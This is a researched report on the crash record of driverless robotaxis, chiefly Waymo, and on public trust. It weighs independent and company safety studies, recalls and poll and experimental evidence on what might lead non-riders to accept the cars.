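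The best independent comparison comes from the same organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines: crash experiences of highly automated vehicles and human drivers* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that would have been reported, or might have been, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

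Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives an overall reduction of about 67%, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the result.

Waymo's own analyses cover more miles. Kusano and colleagues, who include Waymo researchers, published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers in 2024, covering 7.1 million miles, and in 2025, covering 56.7 million. Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website, which had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human rate, which it raises to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, based on Waymo's published rates.

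Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of claims by other people for damage or injury. Di Lillo and colleagues published the first in 2024. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the second, which also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars because they tend to have better safety equipment.

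| Analysis | Who did it | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Reduction per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways | 68% in police-reportable crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | Waymo | 7.1 million | Human benchmark rates | 55% in police-reported crashes, 80% in injury crashes |
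| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | Waymo | 56.7 million | Human benchmark rates | 92% in pedestrian injury crashes, 96% in intersection injury crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Waymo | 271.3 million | Human drivers, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in crashes causing serious injury or death |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | Swiss Re and Waymo | 3.8 million | Human-driven cars, adjusted by postcode | 76% in property-damage claims, no injury claims |
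| Second claims study | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | All human-driven cars | 88% in property-damage claims, 92% in injury claims |
| Second claims study | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Newer human-driven cars | 86% in property-damage claims, 90% in injury claims |

These analyses measure one company's safety record in different ways, but they share many of the same miles, so they don't independently confirm that record. Their agreement still makes it unlikely that a flaw in one method produced the whole difference.

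*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an insurance trade body, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims. NAMIC says insurers can't price automated miles differently from human-driven ones without this data.

The injury figures probably make the cars look safer for passengers than they are, because about half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes across companies and found that 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't explain the lower overall crash rate, however. Waymo also points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board,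 and crashes that set off an airbag were 82% less frequent too.

Other drivers seem to cause many of the crashes involving driverless cars. Jang estimated that in serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 major crashes and blamed most on human error. The clearest exception was a mechanical failure in Austin, where a Waymo's front wheel came off and its passenger suffered a minor injury.

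### Why deaths are too rare to compare

Deaths are what many people fear most, but fatal crashes are so infrequent that even a large fleet takes years to show a difference. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, which works out as

222,000 million ÷ 4,895 ≈ 45 million miles per fatal crash.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles. At the human rate of one per 45.4 million miles, it would have had about 1.1. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes over that distance about 33% of the time (e^−1.1). To bring that chance down to 5%, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles (3 × 45.4 million) without a fatal crash.

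Waymo vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area reported that another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo in a fatal pile-up in San Francisco. Reyes Law, a law firm that has tallied the federal reports, lists a later death in Tempe and another in Dallas in August 2026. In Dallas, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). These crashes count in a comparison of involvement rates even if the Waymo was not at fault, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault.

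Suppose San Francisco and Tempe were the only fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The human rate would predict about six, and the chance of two or fewer would be

e^−6 × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) ≈ 6%.

The result is encouraging but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to test deaths separately. If its cars were half as deadly as human drivers, researchers would need roughly a billion miles of driving for a good chance of showing that.

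### Operators without a comparable record

Tesla, Zoox and the now-closed Cruise have not published mileage that would allow the same comparison. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but without mileage figures they could not tell whether that was many or few. Nothing comparable seems to be available for Chinese services either.

Raw crash counts are no substitute for crash rates per mile. According to Reyes Law's tally, Waymo was involved in 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-driving crashes that companies reported from June 2025 to July 2026. But Waymo also runs by far the largest US fleet, so the count doesn't show that it is the most dangerous operator. Jang's method doesn't need mileage because it compares types of crash, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash.

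A non-rider whose city has only Tesla or Zoox therefore has no good crash rate for judging those cars. Waymo's record shows what this technology can do, but other companies' cars have different sensors and software.

### In which direction do non-riders err?

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is, so checking people's trust requires a measure of reliability for the vehicle and conditions they are judging. Waymo has such a measure for ordinary streets in a few cities. By that measure, anyone who thinks an average driver there is safer than a Waymo trusts the cars too little.

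The poll can't show how many people make that mistake, because its question was about "a driverless car" and respondents had to imagine one. They also had less evidence in May than they would now, since most of the large comparisons came from Waymo or its partners until the independent study came out in July. People who discounted a company's claims about its own product had some reason to be unsure.

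Drivers who trust themselves more than the car are harder to judge. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a careful driver gains less from switching than the average driver does. Suppose a careful driver crashes half as often as average. Waymo's crash rate is 0.32 of the human average, so it would still crash 36% less often than that driver (0.32 ÷ 0.5 = 0.64). To match Waymo, a driver would have to crash about a third as often as average. Some people probably do, but far fewer than the 72% of Americans who told YouGov that they would be safer driving themselves.

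In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, argued that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. That may be true of some non-riders. Others may not know the safety figures, or may worry about things the figures don't measure.

### What crash averages leave out

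Driverless cars can make mistakes that an attentive human rarely would. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was still crossing, and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were being picked up and dropped off, according to an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025).

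Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet by mid-November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) explains. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so these incidents would not have raised its crash rate. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally very often, but no study seems to have compared their rate with Waymo's.

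A flaw in driving software may also affect every car that runs it, whereas one driver's misjudgment of a school bus doesn't affect how other people drive. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). One fix can correct a fault in all the cars, if it works, but the next update could still introduce a new problem even if the average safety record over past miles is good.

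The safety record covers a narrow range of places. The comparisons leave out freeways and cover cities that get little snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the independent study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Someone in Minneapolis can doubt that a robotaxi could handle January there without contradicting this evidence.

Company involvement is another reason for caution, though Waymo lets anyone download the data behind its figures. Teoh and colleagues, who are independent researchers, still relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash accounts written by operators. Jang found that such accounts often leave out facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. For example, when an airbag deployed, the account failed to mention it in 18% of crashes. Teoh and colleagues checked the airbag field separately, but they could have missed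 other signs of a serious crash. If they missed a third of Waymo's crashes, the true number would be 96 instead of 64, and the reduction would be 52% instead of 68%. Missing details would have to be very common to eliminate the reduction.

The safety record also matters to people outside the car. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians and estimates that human drivers would have had 93. For crashes that injured cyclists, the figures are 9 and 65. The independent study had only one such crash involving a pedestrian and three involving cyclists, too few to confirm the difference.

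These rates may leave out some harm to others. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, to match the way police record crashes, so it would miss a collision between two other vehicles trying to avoid a Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV driver who tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

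Robotaxis could also add traffic. Waymo argues that its service would cause a net rise in crashes only if it increased total driving by more than 80%, but the threshold depends on what the trips replace. Robotaxis that replace car trips would have to drive more than five miles for each mile replaced to produce more injury crashes (1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6), while every robotaxi mile that replaces train travel adds some risk.

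### Confusion with driver assistance

People can trust driverless cars too little and driver assistance too much. AAA's 2023 survey found that 22% of Americans expected systems like Autopilot to drive unsupervised. Nearly one in ten drivers believed they could buy a car that would drive itself while they slept, Automotive Fleet reported, although no such car was on sale.

Wrongly avoiding a robotaxi may put someone in a somewhat riskier car, but a person who overrates driver assistance and falls asleep while using it could die on that trip. The survey is nearly four years old, and it doesn't show whether the people who overrate driver assistance are the same ones who distrust robotaxis.

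Confusion also makes safety claims harder to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary, reports Tesla's claim that its "Full Self-Driving" system has about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, but disputes the company's methods. Even if the figure were right, it would describe a car with a human ready to correct it, so a passenger can't use it to judge a Tesla with nobody at the wheel. Crashes under driver assistance are equally poor evidence against Waymo.

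### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

Some people may accept that the cars are safer than human drivers and still think they are not safe enough. Liu, Yang and Xu tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), a survey of 499 people in China. Each person saw scenarios with different levels of traffic risk, for either self-driving or human-driven vehicles, and said whether the risk was acceptable. For each kind of vehicle, the researchers then fitted a curve of the form

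share accepting = a − b × log(risk)

and compared the risks that the same share of people would accept. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

The lower standard, if applied to injury crashes, would require a 75% to 80% reduction, which Waymo meets on both its own figures and the independent ones. A hundredfold improvement would require a 99% reduction, which no large comparison has found.

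Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan studied the reasons for such demands in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), which reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 people. They attributed the demands to algorithm aversion and to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this would see a car only slightly safer than the average driver as less safe than their own driving. The researchers tried to reduce these biases but found it difficult.

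Demanding a high level of safety isn't always a bias, though. A minority of drivers cause a large share of crashes, so most drivers can be safer than the mean. People might also reasonably want a safety margin to allow for uncertain data, faults that affect a whole fleet, or risks they didn't choose to take.

Both papers also rely on what people say about hypothetical cars. Few people know how often human drivers crash, so those who ask for cars that are "five times safer" may be expressing a general wish for reassurance more than a threshold they would use when deciding whether to ride.

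## What would make people accept a vehicle they cannot override?

Non-riders say they want stricter rules, a person they can reach and proof that the cars are safe, but researchers have barely tested whether meeting these demands would change anyone's mind. The best experimental evidence supports explaining what the car is doing, and most of it comes from driving simulators. Waymo has meanwhile doubled its rides, but the public's willingness to ride has not measurably risen.

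A condition may also produce one kind of acceptance but not the other. For example, a law requiring independent tests might persuade someone to tolerate driverless cars in their city even though they would still never ride in one.

Polls can show which conditions people ask for, but people often can't predict what would change their minds. A randomized experiment can show whether a condition raises trust, and ride records can show whether it changes what people do. The table compares the candidate conditions on all three kinds of evidence.

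| Condition | Do people ask for it? | Is there experimental evidence that it raises trust? | Has it changed use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and independent approval | Yes, by large majorities | Apparently none | Regulators decide where people can ride, but the effect on demand is unknown |
| Clear liability | Many are unsure who is responsible | Apparently none | Unknown |
| A human on board or on call | Yes | No study has isolated it | Unknown |
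| A way to stop and get out | Yes | Only in combination with other features | Unknown |
| Explanations from the car | Some do | Yes, mainly in simulators | Unknown |
| Published safety figures | Yes | Mixed | No clear sign |
| Other people's accounts | Yes | Apparently none | Some people cite a friend's recommendation |
| A trial ride | Rarely asked | Trust rises after a ride, but without a control group | Unknown |
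| Lower price and more convenience | Many expect lower fares | Not a question of trust | Probably |

### Regulation and independent approval

In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 71% of Americans wanted driverless cars to be more regulated, including 49% who wanted "much more" regulation. Only 6% wanted less. The groups that most wanted regulation were the least interested in riding, so these results don't show that tighter rules would win people over. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% wanted much more regulation and 18% wanted to ride, compared with 30% and 42% of people under 30. Some respondents may be asking for regulation because they want fewer of the cars.

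In FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), 80% to 83% of respondents in Austin, Dallas and Houston supported making companies report all collisions to government agencies, and 72% to 79% supported mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. The poll came from SAVE-US, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, so its questions may have encouraged these answers. Companies have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021. Respondents may have wanted broader reporting, or they may not have known about this requirement, in which case it could not have reassured them.

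Texas lets companies certify that their own vehicles meet the state's requirements. California's regulators must approve a service before it opens, and they also review how the company will look after passengers. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked one state agency to approve its updated passenger safety plan after another had approved a larger service area.

California's system of official approval is stricter than Texas's, but two surveys give no sign that it has made Californians confident in driverless vehicles. In the USC Schaeffer Center's survey, 9% of Los Angeles County residents rated the vehicles safe from accidents. In the other survey, 36% of respondents in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered them safe. The surveys worded their questions differently, so the gap doesn't show that Texans are more trusting.

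A strict regulator might also worry people. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after the cars entered construction zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A non-rider could take the ban as proof that a competent regulator is watching the company, or that the cars were dangerous all along.

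Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes the standard of a careful and competent driver. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who ran the government's 2026 workshops on the standard, noted that earlier research had found it poorly defined and understood. The government has since consulted, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the principles it will use to decide whether a vehicle can go on public roads.

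Who checks a vehicle's safety may matter as much as the standard it must meet. Consumer Reports (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that somebody independent should verify their safety claims. Many of the British workshop participants felt the same way. An earlier poll commissioned by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety comes closest to asking whether rules would change people's minds. According to ITS Digest's *Americans Concerned About Sharing Roadways with Driverless Cars*, the poll found that 83% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and that many believed set standards could ease their concerns. However, respondents were predicting their own feelings, and the group wants such standards.

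### Clear liability

In The Harris Poll's survey of 1,000 UK adults in January 2026, 59% were unsure who would be responsible in an incident involving a driverless taxi. Texans had firmer views when given options to choose from. In RABA Research's *RABA Texas Survey* (2023), 53% would hold both the company operating the vehicle and the owner of its software responsible, while 12% chose only the software's owner.

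In Britain, a 2018 act already requires the insurer of a car that was driving itself to pay people injured in a crash, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 act makes companies, not passengers, responsible for how a driverless vehicle behaves. Some of the 59% may therefore only need to learn about these laws, though others might doubt that a large company would pay without contesting the claim.

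Liability could affect trust in a second way. Some passengers may trust taxi drivers because a driver who crashes could lose their livelihood. If so, a rule that makes the operator of a driverless vehicle pay heavily for crashes might partly replace that reassurance. Researchers don't appear to have tested this.

### A human to call and a way out

Most people say they want a human involved. In the Harris survey, 81% said a human driver was important when using taxis, and 69% wanted access to human assistance. In RABA Research's survey, 80% of Texans supported a proposal to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle on the state's highways. The Texans could answer only yes or no, and had just answered questions about the threat to public safety and workers' jobs, which probably raised support. The proposal also covered trucks, so their support is weak evidence of what people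 want in a taxi.

Robotaxis already have a support line and a button for asking the car to pull over, but polls haven't shown how many non-riders know this. Support staff may also be hard to reach or unhelpful. In its 2023 study of Phoenix and San Francisco, J.D. Power found that customer support during the ride was among the features that people considered important but rated lowest for satisfaction.

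The existing studies of stop buttons and attendants can't separate the effect of either one from the rest of the ride. A survey experiment could at least measure how non-riders react to a description of a ride. Researchers would describe the same robotaxi trip to everyone, then give each person one randomly chosen fact, such as that an independent regulator tested the car, that the company must pay for any injury, or that a passenger can stop the car and get out. A control group would get no extra fact. A fact that made no difference to people's answers would be unlikely to persuade many of them to ride.

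### Explanations of what the car sees and intends

Researchers have tested explanations more thoroughly than any other condition for acceptance. In an experiment published by Na Du, Jacob Haspiel and colleagues in 2019, 32 people rode in a simulated automated vehicle that handled explanations in four ways: it gave none, explained an action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or explained it and let the person approve or reject it. Participants trusted the car more when it explained itself before acting, but they were no less anxious.

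The content of the explanation also seems to matter. Kaufman and colleagues cite one study in which telling people why the car was acting improved trust, and another in which displays that imitated human explanations did. The first, by Jeamin Koo and colleagues, used a simulated car that could brake by itself. Drivers preferred hearing a reason, such as an obstacle ahead, to hearing only that the car was braking. Hearing both messages led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

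Lia Morra and colleagues put people in a virtual-reality car and varied how much its display showed. A complete picture of the surroundings took more mental effort to follow but made the ride less stressful, according to the summary in *Information vs situation*. People who had seen the fuller display were also more willing to test a real automated vehicle, though the study did not check whether they did.

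These results may not carry over to robotaxis, because participants often had a driver's role. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, 206 people with driving licences saw computer-generated road scenes with either a lot or a little information from the car. They chose an action and then rated their trust. A driver can use an explanation to decide what to do next, but a robotaxi passenger cannot act on it. Some of the blind passengers Ma and colleagues interviewed found a commentary stressful for that reason.

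A display can also reveal the car's mistakes, as some of the first-time riders in Guangzhou found. If the screen accurately shows what the car has detected, riders may be right to lose some trust in the car.

The British government decided that explainability did not need its own safety principle, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). It took the same view of a vehicle's ability to drive without human control. Companies will therefore have some freedom to decide how much information their cars give passengers.

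### Safety figures

The Progressive Policy Institute says in *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) that people fear the cars partly because accessible, comparable and independent data is lacking. That is plausible, but experiments have had mixed results. In Avetisian and colleagues' study, people had similar levels of initial trust whether they read a favourable text or one with unfavourable crash figures. Emily Anania and colleagues found in 2018 that people were more willing to ride after receiving favourable information than after receiving unfavourable information. Shariff and colleagues had little success reducing the biases they thought made people demand extreme safety.

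The experiments don't show how non-riders would react to a figure like the 68% lower crash rate that an independent institute reported for Waymo. Researchers would need to vary both the figure and its source to find out. Readers might be more likely to believe the figure if they thought it came from insurers rather than from Waymo.

Outside experiments, publishing safety figures has not visibly changed public opinion. Waymo (2026) estimated from its record that it had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles, and it had been publishing comparisons for years. Yet the tiny share of Americans who thought a driverless car was safer to ride in than one driven by an average person barely changed between March 2025 and May 2026. Most people have probably never seen the figures, so the lack of change is better evidence of their limited reach than of a failure to persuade.

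Figures may not be enough even for people who see them. Bryan Reimer, a transport researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in JD Power's June 2026 release that the industry needs clear accountability and rules as well as open performance data. He also argued that it should expand only where evidence supports confidence.

### What other people say about their rides

In J.D. Power's 2023 study, 81% of non-riders wanted to hear about other people's experiences before riding in a robotaxi. These non-riders were in Phoenix or San Francisco and had seen a robotaxi, so they were more likely than most people to know a passenger. In the same study, 37% of people cited a recommendation from a friend or colleague as a reason for their interest, and 40% cited curiosity. Word of mouth therefore seems to bring in some riders, though people whose friends have robotaxi accounts may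 have been likely to ride anyway.

Like a single ride, friends' stories are a poor guide to the risk of a crash. If robotaxis crashed once in every 1,000 trips, an alarmingly high rate, a non-rider who heard about 100 rides would still have about a 90% chance of hearing of no crashes (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Friends can tell a non-rider much more about whether the car stopped in a sensible place, how long support took to answer and whether the ride felt strange. Many non-riders worry about these things, and crash statistics leave them out.

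### Trial rides, price and convenience

A free first ride has the most direct evidence, but nobody has shown that the trust people gain lasts or leads them to take paid trips. Offering a free ride also doesn't build trust among people who refuse to take it.

People might find it easier to start with a trip where less is at stake. In JD Power's 2026 survey of US vehicle owners, 54% had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children. A delivery would let a household see the vehicle at work without riding in it, although they would learn little about how a ride feels.

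Low fares can lead people to ride without changing what they think of the car. Half of the respondents in the Harris survey expected driverless taxis to charge lower fares. Americans were less hopeful about cost. In YouGov's list of advantages, 20% ticked lower cost, while 45% ticked not having to tip and 40% ticked availability at all hours.

Many early customers chose a driverless car even though it cost more than a ride with a driver. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. A 20% tip would raise the Uber fare to about $18.70, closing most of the gap. These customers were probably unusually keen on driverless cars, so their choice doesn't show that a reluctant person would ignore the price. The student in Wuhan who paid a quarter of the normal taxi fare may be a better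 guide to what attracts undecided people.

Convenience seems to affect use quickly. According to Hubbard, Waymo averaged about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August 2026, after it took its cars off the freeways. The average rose 24% to about 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. Holidays and a growing service area could explain some of the change, but passengers' trust is unlikely to have grown that much in a few weeks. California's new freeway ban will be another test of how convenience affects use.

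### Use can grow while trust stands still

Waymo's paid rides rose from about 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in late March 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026). In November the company still put its volume at "over half a million" a week. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who wanted to ride did not clearly change.

Waymo could double its rides without persuading anyone new because many willing people had not yet had the chance to ride. In a YouGov poll, 13% of adult citizens said they would "definitely" want to ride, which is equivalent to roughly 30 million people. Half a million rides a week is two rides each for 250,000 people. Compton reported that tens of thousands of people had already signed up when Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. For now, the number of cars and cities probably limits the number of rides more than public distrust does.

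For the same reason, ride volumes are a poor measure of trust. A few enthusiasts can take many trips, and the totals leave out everyone who looked at the app and chose a human driver.

The Harris survey gives more direct evidence that people may ride without full trust. Four in ten respondents said they would be likely to consider using a driverless taxi in a city, while 81% said a human driver was important. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 21% of respondents must have said both. Forty-nine per cent thought driverless taxis would be less safe, but they may not overlap with the 40% who would consider using one, so the published totals don't show that anyone would ride in a car they considered more dangerous.

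The Harris Poll summarises this pattern in an "Autonomous Acceptance Gap":

gap = likelihood of using a driverless taxi − attitude to autonomy and less human contact

Both parts run from 0 to 100. People with a gap above 20 are "Pragmatic Adopters", who make up 31% of the sample. The label can mislead, because someone who scores 25 for likelihood and 0 for attitude counts as an adopter despite being unlikely to ride. The second part also mixes comfort with the technology and comfort with having no driver to talk to. The survey supports a general difference between willingness and comfort, but the 31% is not a forecast of ridership.

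Waymo's impression score fell in YouGov's 2026 brand tracking even as more Americans considered using it, but different people may account for the two changes. The score is the share of people who feel positive about a brand minus the share who feel negative. If 10% liked Waymo and 5% disliked it at first, and later 14% liked it and 12% disliked it, the score would fall from 5 to 2 even though more people liked the company. As Waymo became better known, people who had never thought about it may have formed opinions, some positive and some negative.

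Consideration may also have risen because the service spread to new cities during the year, so more people could use it. In June Waymo launched its first national brand campaign, timed to the football World Cup, according to MediaPost's *Ride Share Companies Waymo, Lyft Lean Into Safety, Cost Savings* (2026). Either change could have raised consideration without making anyone trust the cars more.

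### Features that only feel like control

Some features could raise trust without making the car safer. In a 2014 experiment by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley, 100 people used a driving simulator, some with an automated car and others with a comparable car that also had a name, a gender and a human voice. People trusted the second car more, though it drove no better.

Meaningless explanations may also build trust. Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people recommendations from a nutrition app with a real explanation, a meaningless one or none. The meaningless explanation seemed to produce about as much trust as the real one. Each group had only around ten people, too few to show that the two were equal, but the result is a reason to be careful when a company reports that passengers like its screen.

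*From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* examines whether familiar styling inside an automated vehicle influences acceptance through perceived control and trust. A cabin that looks like an ordinary car's might well calm a nervous passenger, but it does not make the vehicle any better at detecting cyclists.

This kind of reassurance may give a better trip to someone who is needlessly frightened of a safe car. The danger is that a friendly voice would work just as well in an unsafe one. Passengers can't override a robotaxi, so their main protection is being able to choose another operator, stay at home in bad weather or complain. Misplaced trust makes them less likely to do any of these.

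Researchers could check for this by testing a feature in two cars, one that drives well and one that makes visible mistakes. A useful feature would raise passengers' trust in the good car and lower it in the bad one. If it raised trust equally in both, it would reassure passengers without helping them match their trust to how well the car drives.

Giving passengers real control also has risks, since a frightened or drunk passenger with a brake pedal could stop in fast traffic. A pull-over button avoids some of that danger, but companies should say plainly that pressing it only requests a stop, because a passenger who expects the car to stop instantly may lose trust just when they need the button.

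### Who is unlikely to change their mind?

A third of Americans told YouGov in May 2026 that they definitely would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. That is probably the best starting estimate of how many people nothing would persuade, though some would surely ride if a friend had already booked the car. New evidence or a lower fare is more likely to persuade the 51% who said "probably", "probably not" or "not sure".

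In JD Power's survey, 30% of vehicle owners said automated vehicles would not be valuable to them at any point in their lives. Safety figures, a clear liability rule and a stop button would not change that answer. A change in circumstances might, because owners who did see value most often expected it in retirement. However, people now in retirement are the least willing to ride, so some of these owners may be overestimating how keen they will be.

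Others want something that a driverless car can't offer. They may enjoy driving, want a driver to talk to or need help getting to the door. An attendant could meet some of these needs, but would remove much of the saving from having no driver.

People who object to the loss of drivers' jobs are even harder to win over as riders, because better cars would put more drivers out of work. They may already trust the technology. Retraining or compensating drivers might ease their objection, but that would require a political decision.

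These groups overlap, so their shares can't be added together. They also don't all oppose the vehicles in the same way. A person who will never ride in one may still accept them on the roads if the rules are strict enough, and regulation may increase that kind of acceptance more than it increases ridership.

### Is acceptance the right goal?

Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen object to looking for ways to make people accept the cars. In *Rejecting acceptance* (2021), they describe a common assumption among policymakers and companies that greater awareness will lead people to accept the technology and then adopt it, which implies that anyone who still disagrees is badly informed. They argue that this treats people as future users instead of citizens, and the technology as finished when society could still shape it.

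Batur and Pendyala's survey supports the argument. It found that 74% of Americans agreed that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, the same share that wanted to be able to take manual control. Better information about crash rates would not satisfy someone who wants a say in where the cars may go. Stilgoe had earlier warned that poor policy could leave cities with more congestion and less pleasant streets, which could happen even if the cars never crashed.

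When people discuss driverless cars mainly as a technical matter, they may overlook other ways to improve transport (Cohen et al., 2020). A resident can prefer more buses without being mistaken about robotaxis.

But some fears rest on factual claims that evidence can test. Anyone who believes that an average human driver in Phoenix crashes less often than a Waymo is very probably wrong, and telling them so doesn't insult them as a citizen. Such beliefs seem to matter to trust. *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a survey of young adults, found that respondents' views of the cars' risks and benefits were among the strongest predictors of trust, while personality predicted it poorly. This is only a correlation, though, and people may believe the cars are dangerous because they already distrust them for other reasons.

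The two positions are compatible if researchers separate the claims by giving people good evidence about crashes and seeing whether the fear fades. Any objection that remains may be about jobs, public space or who profits, in which case the people raising it deserve a say in the decision. Britain's 2024 act makes some room for this by requiring a driverless taxi service to get the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, before it can get a permit.
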